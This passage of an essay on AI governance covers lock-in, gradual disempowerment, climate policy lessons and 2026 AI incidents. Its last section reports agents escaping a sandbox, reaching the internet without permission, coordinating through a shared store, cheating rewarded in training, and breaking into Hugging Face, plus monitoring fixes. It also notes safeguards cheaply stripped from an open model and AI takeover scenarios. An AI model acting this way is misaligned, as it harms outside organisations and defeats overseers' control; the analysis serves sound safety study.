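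Weak tests can provide useful evidence when combined. Suppose that ten tests each catch only 10 per cent of unsafe models, and that each misses for different reasons. An unsafe model would then pass all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and a clean record would lower a 10 per cent risk to about 4 per cent, which is most of the reduction achieved by the single 80 per cent test. Independence matters more than the number of tests, because if an unsafe model recognised all ten in the same way, people would learn almost nothing new from its passing the last nine.

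## How small reversible choices can add up to lock-in

A trustworthy warning helps only if somebody can still undo the step that caused the harm. Incrementalists expect small steps to be easy to undo, and individually they usually are. A firm that gives one clerk's work to an AI can rehire the clerk next month. After ten years of such decisions, the clerks have other careers, the college that trained them has closed its course, and only the AI can navigate the firm's records. The firm has reached lock-in, a state that is very hard or impossible to leave, even though it could have reversed each decision at the time.

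### Two hundred small risks

Lock-in can happen simply because a few steps turn out to be permanent. Suppose a society makes 200 independent choices about AI, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one is irreversible is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Some permanent changes are good, such as the eradication of smallpox, so the chance of a permanent change is not the same as the chance of a disaster. If one irreversible choice in ten does serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful and permanent choice is about 10 per cent.

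This calculation assumes that the choices are independent, and the risk changes if they are not. If all 200 depend on the same fact, such as whether one widely used model has a hidden fault, the chance that any of them is irreversible falls to 0.5 per cent, but if one is, they all are. Earlier choices can also make later ones riskier. If the risk climbs steadily from almost nothing at the first choice to 1 per cent at the last, the total is still about 63 per cent, but the risk is 22 per cent over the first hundred choices and 53 per cent over the second hundred, so people who got through the first hundred safely would be wrong to expect the second hundred to be as safe.

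The calculation also treats irreversibility as a property of single choices. Every choice can be fully reversible and the combination still not be.

### The last train from Ithaca

The economist Alfred Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, described one way this happens. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, the only reliable way in or out of the town in bad weather. Most of the time people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, so the railway lost money and stopped the service.

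Suppose that 10,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year to keep the train for snowy days, and that the line lost $150,000 a year. Their combined $200,000 would have more than covered the loss. But they could only buy tickets for particular trips, and on most days driving was the better choice. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces, Kahn argues that a hundred consumers who each choose a small option might have voted against the large outcome if asked. He thought consumers could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

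### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled two competing technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer either technology.

Suppose firms are choosing between AI models A and B. A firm gets 10 points from the model it prefers and 7.5 from the other. It also gets 1 point for each firm that has already adopted the model it chooses, because popular models attract better tools and more trained staff. Once one model leads by three adopters, even firms that prefer the other do better by joining the leader, since 7.5 + 3 is more than 10. The table shows what happens when six firms, three preferring each model, arrive in different orders.

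| Preferences, in order of arrival | Choices | What the seventh firm will choose |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B | All six choose A | A, whatever it prefers |
| B, B, B, A, A, A | All six choose B | B, whatever it prefers |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | Three choose each | Whichever it prefers |

The firms are the same each time, and only the order differs. With these numbers, one model takes over after nine adopters on average. Arthur proved that when returns increase in this way, one technology eventually takes over (see *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*).

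The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose all firms are alike. A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and B is worth 4, but each adoption raises A's value to the next adopter by 1 point and B's by 3. The first firm picks A, and so does every firm after it, because B is still worth only 4 points to whoever adopts it first. The first ten firms get 145 points between them. If they had all chosen B, they would have got 175.

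Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, doubt that markets often make this kind of mistake. In the example, anyone who owned B and foresaw its promise could offer discounts worth 6 points to the first firm and 3 to the second, and later firms would need none. They accept that people often regret choices that are hard to change. But they don't count this as a market error if nobody could have known better at the time, and they argue that avoidable errors require "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". For instance, Sony's Betamax video recorders reached the shops before VHS and still lost, but Margolis and Liebowitz think buyers had a good reason to prefer VHS, because its tapes recorded for longer.

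This is a good defence of markets, but it offers little reassurance to a muddler, who expects to make mistakes that nobody could have foreseen and needs to be able to correct them later. Once ten firms have adopted A, B's owner would have to offer discounts worth about 51 points, instead of 9, before firms would choose B without a discount. Collingridge's dilemma has the same form.

### Chinese models in American firms

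American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be an early case of this kind of lock-in. In July 2026 the chairs of two congressional committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese AI. The chairs recognised that companies may choose such models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

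In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that these sensible choices could add up to a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. A congressional committee had called their equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers went on buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

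Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, took the warning to mean that removing Chinese models would also take years and cost billions. The chairs write in their foreword that removing foreign technology such as Huawei's takes years, but they say only that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

Evidence from the companies also suggests that replacing a model takes months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The company had a reason to sound flexible, and the committee chairs had a reason to sound alarmed, but six months is plausible for software. The economist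 Paul David listed three conditions for this kind of dependence, which *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, illustrates with railways. The parts of a system must fit together, a common standard must become more useful as more people use it, and the investment must be hard to reverse. A company that changes its AI model has to retest its software, but it doesn't have to rebuild physical infrastructure such as railway track.

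Replacing Chinese models across the whole economy could take longer, because many users may not know they have them. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading online library of open models. Companies also need something to switch to. In the ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If that gap widens, switching will become harder even for companies that adopt no more Chinese models.

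Publishing the models was the only one of these steps that could not be reversed, and it let others weaken the models' safeguards. The committees' report includes an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole civilisation could reach lock-in this way, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take power. The argument has six premises.

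1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
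5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to shape laws.
6. If several systems stop serving people together, people will lose the power to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

Much of the argument depends on the premise that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so the economy has to produce what people want. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil and are less answerable to their citizens because they depend less on them.

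Competition encourages each step. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that has automated its army. Prosperity can hide the change. If people's incomes double while the economy grows tenfold, their share of all income falls by four fifths.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the world's work, the third premise would be only partly true. The scenario does depend on this assumption, but METR's measurements show no sign of a stall so far.

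The step from the second premise to the third is more open to doubt, because people may keep their deliberate influence after losing the other kind. Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Both sides are extrapolating, because no state has ever been able to do without its people altogether.

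The fifth premise can also work in people's favour, since governments restrain companies and voters restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such help may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer needs their taxes. This shows that a basic income would leave people vulnerable to the government, but not that the government would take advantage of them.

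The least secure claim is that the loss of human influence would be "effectively irreversible". Voters who lost their jobs early in the process would have a strong motive to resist, and their votes would still count. The loss would become irreversible only if they missed that chance, perhaps because they were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. An incrementalist could adopt such measures at once, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

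### Competition among the kind and the greedy

The 2025 forum debate in which somebody brought up the steam engine had begun with a bleaker argument, in a post whose author granted the optimists a great deal. The post assumes that:

- governments can't agree to halt AI or control its development worldwide;
- superintelligent AIs turn out to be somewhat kind;
- experiments on near-human AIs teach researchers a fair amount about stronger ones;
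- people control the stronger AIs well enough to build good defences against dangerous ones;
- nobody fully solves alignment before many powerful, partly aligned AIs come to dominate the solar system.

The author considers these assumptions unrealistically favourable but still expects a bad result. Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, the author argues that digital minds are easy to copy and alter, so some will eventually care mainly about acquiring resources. These will make more copies of themselves than others do, and the copies will share their priorities. This may do little harm as long as the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter and energy. Once these run out, AIs that take the land and sunlight humans need will outcompete those that don't. The author guesses, with moderate confidence, that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years.

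Such selection can work quickly. Suppose 1,000 groups of AIs start with equal resources, and one grows by 50 per cent a year while the other 999 grow by 10 per cent. After 23 years the fast group owns more than all the others combined. Each of the others is by then about nine times richer than at the start, so none has suffered a loss that would prompt a correction.

The conditions that selection needs may not hold, though. The author concedes that some religious communities have far more children than their neighbours and have not come to dominate. AIs might also copy their values exactly, which living things can't do, so a kind AI could have kind descendants indefinitely. And AIs could agree to restrain any group that grabbed too much. The author accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but thinks it has to be made while the AIs that care about others are still stronger.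 Nobody has evidence about how long they would stay stronger.

Another participant thought the argument didn't depend on evolution. If AI gave a few people enormous power over everyone else, they might behave as colonial powers did, even if their AIs obeyed them perfectly. This version needs fewer assumptions about the far future and has many historical precedents.

### Getting out again

Lock-in is often temporary. Railways have nearly always copied the track width of the lines they connect to, and are reluctant to change it unless their neighbours do. But in 1886 the railways of the American South agreed to change together, and workers moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in two days. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of the economist, gives Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over AltaVista as examples of lock-in, though both losers had once been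 well ahead.

A reversal can also be expensive but still possible. The $5 billion for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment comes to about $15 per American. But railway managers and Congress could act because they were in charge. These examples are therefore reassuring about DoorDash's models, but less so about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to decide to reverse course.

Designed end states can lock people in too. A safeguard that stopped greedy AIs from ever taking over would have to be strong enough to restrain all of them permanently. If its designers had made a mistake, it might be impossible to correct. Plan A's handover to AIs carries a similar risk. Lock-in is therefore a reason to be wary of any irreversible step, whether it is part of a plan or of a series of improvised decisions.

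### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how much extra caution irreversibility justifies. They considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. If developers can't restore the land and people will know more later, preserving it for now has extra value because it keeps both choices open. A planner should count that value even if they aren't averse to risk.

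Suppose a government is deciding whether to replace all its human air traffic controllers with AI. The change would bring a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 70 per cent chance that it goes well, which would be worth 50, and a 30 per cent chance that it goes badly, which would be worth −80.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Replace everyone now, with no way back | 10 + 35 − 24 = 21 |
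| Wait a year, learn how it would go, then decide | 35 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then replace everyone | 35 − 24 = 11 |
| Replace a tenth of them now with no way back, learn, then decide on the rest | 1 + 35 − 2.4 = 33.6 |
| Replace everyone now, and pay 20 to reverse it if it goes badly | 10 + 35 − 6 = 39 |

Replacing everyone now looks worthwhile, since 21 is more than nothing, but waiting is much better if the government will learn something in the meantime. But if it can reverse the decision for 20, it should replace everyone now. Waiting becomes the better choice once reversal costs more than about 33.

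Incrementalists usually object to delay because waiting is pointless if people can learn only by trying. In that case, a small trial gets most of the benefit, provided its results apply to the whole system. This is more likely to be true of a trial of air traffic control in one region than of a change that works through competition between entire economies. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance when patients die for lack of a medicine that AI would have found sooner.

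Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also requires a decision-maker who takes the whole loss into account. A resident of Ithaca who drove to New York on a sunny day gave up nothing, because the train would still be running tomorrow. Only someone responsible for the whole line, with money to subsidise it, had a reason to value keeping it open. A firm that replaces one clerk with AI is in the same position as the resident, because it can still hire another clerk as long as most other firms haven't replaced theirs.

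## What climate policy shows about slow correction

A driver filling a tank with petrol, like a firm replacing one clerk with AI, has no measurable effect on the overall outcome. But the combined emissions from billions of tanks change the climate, and the carbon dioxide is hard to remove. Governments have been trying to limit the damage since 1992, which makes climate policy the fullest record of an incremental response to a slow-building global risk.

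### From Rio to Antalya

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments opened a framework convention for signature. It committed them to keeping greenhouse gases below a level that would dangerously disturb the climate, but it didn't specify that level or how much each country had to cut. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, developed countries promised to bring their combined emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and they could trade the right to emit. China and India had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

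Many governments hoped to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009, but they couldn't. A small group of leaders wrote a short accord instead, and countries later filled in their own pledges. In Paris in 2015, negotiators formalized this improvised approach. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, after a joint review.

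| | What negotiators designed | What they left to mutual adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **Convention, 1992** | A general goal, regular meetings and reporting | Who cuts emissions, and by how much |
| **Kyoto, 1997** | National targets, deadlines and a market in emission rights | How each country meets its target |
| **Copenhagen, 2009** | A 2°C limit, in outline | Every pledge |
| **Paris, 2015** | Temperature goals, a five-year cycle and reporting rules | The size of every pledge and the policies behind it |

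Climate policy is not a pure case of muddling through, because governments have shared a goal since 1992 and a numerical target since about 2010. Katzke and Bullock wanted AI governance to start from a stated goal, but having one in climate policy did not lead governments to agree on how to reach it.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that November's climate conference in Antalya, the longest yet, ended without an overall pact. A few countries had blocked any mention of fossil fuels, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), and a larger group refused to sign a text without one. Because the conference works by consensus, either group could block a deal. Although this designed process stalled, partisan mutual adjustment continued outside it, as about 80 countries adopted a target of getting 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by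 2035.

### The score, counted both ways

Expected warming has fallen since 2014, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, projected 3.7 to 4.8°C by 2100 if governments made no further effort. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose yearly Emissions Gap Report compares pledges with the cuts needed, now projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

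It is hard to say how much of the fall in projected warming policymakers can take credit for. Estimates of the warming the world was heading for when governments signed the Paris Agreement range from 3–3.5°C, in Tap chi Moi truong's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, to around 4°C, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The improvement since then could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 degrees. Part of it reflects changes of method rather than correction. These accounted for 0.1 degrees of the fall in UNEP's estimate from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The improvement also seems to have stopped. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent group that rates governments' policies, puts projected warming at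 2.7°C, slightly above its 2021 estimate, and finds that progress has stalled for five years.

Governments have a poor record of meeting their own climate goals. UNEP puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions growth slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since, but emissions are still rising. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion. The latest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but getting warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after passing it, would take a 45 per cent cut.

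Emissions may be nearing a turning point. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 per cent drop in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year. But some of that drop came from the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, and total carbon dioxide still rose because of fires and forest loss. Someone who had expected 4°C of warming can fairly call the whole record a partial success. That judgement is harder to accept on a low-lying island, where, according to a UN report quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

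### Cheap solar power that nobody planned

The best progress on climate has been in solar and wind power, and it owes little to the treaties. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. UNEP notes that solar and wind have consistently outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015.

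Solar panels get cheaper as companies make more of them, typically by about 20 per cent each time the total ever installed doubles. After n doublings,

price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ.

World solar capacity doubled about ten times between 2000 and 2023, which by this rule would cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level. That fall depended on people buying the early, expensive panels. Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners a high price for their solar power for twenty years and charged the cost to electricity customers. Chinese companies used cheap loans and land from local governments to build factories that supplied Germany, and China later became the largest market.

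Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Nearly all of these policies were national, and no international body coordinated them. The 60 per cent is a model estimate and leaves a large role for publicly funded research, but it is enough to make solar power the best climate example of Lindblom's mutual adjustment. The governments didn't share a purpose either. Many German politicians wanted a solar industry at home, and most German panel makers went bankrupt, but the rest of the world still got cheap panels.

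Incrementalists shouldn't claim too much from this, because subsidies given without a common plan worked for a technology that was already well suited to trial and error. Solar panels are small and made by the million, so engineers get many chances to correct a mistake. Governments also subsidised nuclear power for decades, but it became more expensive in America and France. A reactor has most of the warning signs that Collingridge listed.

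### Why a late correction doesn't undo an early error

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends mainly on the total ever emitted, not on this year's emissions. The IPCC's best estimate is roughly

warming = 0.45°C × (total emitted ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes).

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions to zero stops them from causing further warming but does not reverse the warming they have already caused. Five more years of emissions at the present rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which UNEP calculates would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

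When total emissions must stay under a fixed limit, delay means that later cuts have to be faster. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and can emit only 600 billion more. If governments start at once and cut emissions in a straight line, they have 30 years to reach zero, because half of 40 × 30 is 600. If they first wait ten years, they use up 400 billion tonnes and have only ten years left to reach zero, so each year of waiting takes two years off the time available for the cuts.

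The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with emissions of 43.3 billion this year. To stay within that budget, emissions would have to fall in a straight line to zero in about seven years, which nobody expects. UNEP has therefore replaced its old 1.5°C path with one in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then comes back down, after people have removed about 320 billion tonnes from the air. New removal methods, which don't include planting trees, currently remove less in a year than the world emits from fossil fuels in half an hour. Cooling the planet again wouldn't restore species that had died out in the meantime.

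Delay has some advantage, since a solar plant costs far less now than it did in 2010. But the price fell because some people didn't wait. If every government had held off until solar was cheap, it would probably still be expensive.

### Carbon lock-in

Long-lived equipment prolongs the delay. Gregory Unruh used the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 for the way fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them keep each other in place. A coal power station can run for forty years or more. During that time, its owner wants to recover the investment, its workers can vote to protect their jobs, and engineers plan the local grid around it.

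In 2022 the IPCC estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life if people kept using it as before. At the start of 2020, the remaining budget for an even chance of keeping warming under 1.5°C was about 500 billion tonnes. Continuing to use the existing infrastructure as before would therefore exceed the budget, even if nobody built another power station, car or furnace.

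This kind of lock-in is mostly financial, because owners can always close a plant early. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired station in 2024. But British stations were old, and gas and wind power were available to replace them. Many of China's coal stations are young, and closing those would mean writing off much more of their value.

### Kyoto as the wrong trousers

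Much of the academic argument is about whether Kyoto failed because governments lacked the will or because the design was wrong. In their 2007 essay *The Wrong Trousers*, Prins and Rayner blamed the design. They argued that negotiators had borrowed it from treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons and from an American scheme for trading sulphur pollution permits. Those dealt with "tame" problems, which may be complicated but have a definite, achievable end state. They called climate change "wicked" because nobody can define it fully, each part of it is a symptom of some other problem, and there is no point at which anyone can say it is solved.

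Prins and Rayner pointed out that Kyoto measured progress from 1990, just before communist industry collapsed, so Russia and Ukraine could sell "reductions" that climate policy had not caused. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, they noted, governments gave companies more free permits than they needed, and the price fell from over 30 euros a tonne to 20 cents. Prins and Rayner wanted "silver buckshot", meaning many partial policies that are constantly adjusted, instead of a single solution. They argued that diplomats should concentrate on the fewer than twenty countries that produce 80 per cent of emissions, and that governments should spend far more on energy research and on adapting to a warmer world.

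A hostile reply, Crooked Timber's *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto* (2007), called the essay's argument little more than a restatement of the Bush administration's position. That may describe whose interests the argument served, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and later events have fit the essay fairly well. The Paris Agreement dropped centrally set targets, and coalitions of willing countries now do some of what the full UN climate conference can't.

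They were wrong about two important things, though. They thought that subsidies for particular technologies, such as renewable energy, usually went too far, but those subsidies turned out to be the most successful measure of all. They also dismissed Europe's carbon market, which lawmakers later repaired by withdrawing surplus permits. By 2022 the price of a permit had passed 80 euros. The scheme was badly designed but could be corrected, although that took more than a decade.

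### Policies that bind their makers

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, think climate change is worse than wicked. A super wicked problem has four further features:

1. Time is running out, so people who lose a political fight can't simply come back and try again later.
2. The people trying to solve the problem are also causing it.
3. No central authority is strong enough to deal with it.
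4. Governments put off costly action even when they know that waiting will cost more.

Levin and colleagues compare governments to a smoker who means to quit, but not today. The smoker might pay a friend on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday. They want policies that bind a whole society in a similar way, by making it harder to turn back. They advise against one enormous reform because they expect it either to fail in the legislature or to cause such a shock that people resist it. A large reform can also be undone, usually when a new government comes in. They recommend "progressive incrementalism", in which small steps build on each other, rather than classic incrementalism, in which small steps cancel out.

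They suggest asking whether a proposal will be hard to reverse from the start, whether those it covers will support it more over time, and whether it will spread to others. Germany's solar law does well on all three, since owners had twenty-year guarantees, the industry grew, and other countries copied it. Still, it is hard to know beforehand which policies will last. Supporters of America's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 expected the new factories, many of them in Republican districts, to protect it, but in 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut short many of its tax credits.

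This advice also conflicts with the rest of the case for small steps. Cashore looks for policy levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse", according to a summary by the International Public Policy Association. Collingridge wanted nearly the opposite. Since 2005, America has required fuel companies to blend in biofuel, mostly ethanol from maize. Farmers and refiners have come to depend on the rule, and it survives although some researchers think maize ethanol is no better for the climate than petrol. Making a policy hard to reverse is a good idea only when people are much surer of its direction than Lindblom thought they usually are, as they are about cutting fossil fuels.

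### The treaty that tightened

Kyoto's designers hoped to repeat the success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging chemicals that America had already banned from most spray cans. The first limits were modest, and developed countries had to halve their production by about the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received financial help. Even after this quick correction, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

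Prins and Rayner list reasons why the ozone problem was easier. A few multinational companies in a handful of countries made CFCs, the companies were confident of having substitutes to sell, and images of the growing ozone hole persuaded the public. They also say Montreal may have done more to limit warming than full compliance with Kyoto would have, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too.

They also report that Europe blocked an early ban on CFC sprays in 1985, and that many participants thought the delay led to a stricter treaty two years later. They wondered whether the world would have done better if the Kyoto talks had collapsed. The Copenhagen talks came close to testing that idea. When they failed, governments took six years to reach another agreement, which had no binding emissions targets.

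Prins and Rayner drew on the political scientist David Victor's criticism of Kyoto, but Victor takes a different lesson from Montreal. In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), he and the legal scholar Charles Sabel argue that few people knew in 1987 how to replace most CFCs. Technical committees that included engineers from the companies concerned worked out how to do it, one use at a time. A company could get an exemption if it had no alternative, as with asthma inhalers, but otherwise it faced a coming ban and so had good reason to look for a replacement. Sabel and Victor call this experimentalist governance, and they would deal with climate change the same way, industry by industry, starting with small groups of willing governments and firms.

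This is more convincing than Prins and Rayner's division into tame and wicked problems, because it explains why a problem that looked hard in 1987 looks tame now. It doesn't explain everything, since CFCs were also a small part of the economy and no government depended on them for revenue, as several do on oil. Experiments also work only if someone can enforce the penalty for not trying.

### What carries over to AI

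| | Climate change | Ozone layer | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | At 1.7 per cent a year, emissions double in about 41 years | Damage built up over decades | The length of task that models can do doubles in about four months |
| **Measurement** | Tonnes of gas, to within about 10 per cent | Tonnes of CFCs produced | No agreed unit of danger |
| **Actors** | Under 20 countries emit most of the gas, but billions of people burn fuel | A few manufacturers | A few frontier developers, and anyone who downloads an open model |
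| **Partial success** | Every tenth of a degree avoided helps | Every tonne avoided helps | Helps with many harms, perhaps not with loss of control |

Climate policy has been an easy test of how fast institutions can respond. A ten-year delay let yearly emissions grow by about 18 per cent, while the same delay would cover thirty doublings in AI at the current pace. Institutions that couldn't keep up with emissions are unlikely to keep up with AI by working in the same way. But the slowness of climate change also contributed to the delay, because politicians could leave the consequences to their successors. If AI does visible harm within one term of office, governments may react more as they did to the ozone hole.

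The climate record also weakens the hope that better evidence would be enough. By the 1990s scientists could see the problem and had largely traced its cause, so the first two conditions of the correction loop were largely met. The third was not, because nobody had both the authority and the will to act. Much of what followed was drift, as opponents blocked change. AI evaluators are still working on the first two conditions, and the third would remain even if they succeeded.

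More encouragingly, only a few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips, so a treaty on AI could look more like the Montreal Protocol than the Kyoto Protocol. Its members could start with a mild limit and a fixed date for reviewing it. However, they would need a stable measure of what they were limiting. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models as training methods improved. Frontier developers also have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, whereas the chemical companies regulated under Montreal had another product to sell.

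The lesson of solar power applies only partly to AI. Governments could fund better monitoring, security and alignment research until these are cheap enough for every developer to use, and they could begin without a treaty. That would remove one excuse for neglecting safety. But unlike cheap solar power, which gives people a reason to stop burning coal, cheap safety tools don't give anyone a reason to stop building stronger models.

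The largest difference between climate change and AI is that partial success may help little against some AI risks. Governments have missed their climate goals, but 2.8°C of warming would still be much better than 4°C. Many harms from AI, including fraud and lost jobs, can also be partly reduced, and for those the climate record is a fair guide to what muddling through might achieve. But loss of control may be all or nothing. If governments stopped nine out of ten developers from building a model that could seize power, the outcome might still depend on the tenth.

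## What governments and developers actually do

No developer has yet lost control of a model that could seize power. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that AI agents had hacked outside organisations on their own initiative. Muddling through, drifting and following a plan are hard to tell apart until something goes wrong, so how people responded to these incidents is evidence of which they are doing.

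### From the first sign to the alarm

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early warning. Staff told a model, built to work alone for long periods, to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep it away from outside systems, and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other people had already copied the method. The company suspended staff access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that watches whole sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access.

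This was muddling through at its best, apart from the copied method. OpenAI said publicly on 20 July that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from how they behave in use. The same day, its investigators connected a different model's agents to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

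| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store, though the agents are supposed to work separately |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and at about this time an internal team notices such behaviour |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the store, and the security team steps in |
| 8 July | Engineers have rebuilt the store, and agents regain internet access |
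| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved |

An outside investigation by METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the store to communicate, of which 700 joined the attack.

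Staff first saw agents reaching the internet about 54 days before the alert. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about a third in that time, so the delay doesn't fully explain the failure. Staff had seen the problem, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant. They repaired the store and let the tests resume, and within days the agents found another way out.

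### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI found several causes. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

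The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It found that the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test.

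OpenAI therefore knew before July that persistent models look for ways out of sandboxes. It had added monitoring for staff who used such a model, but hadn't extended it to its hacking tests. The work was disjointed in Braybrooke and Lindblom's sense, so the team running the tests didn't apply the other team's correction.

### Two pauses in three months

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now monitored far more of its training and testing, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were expected to stop the work if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false.

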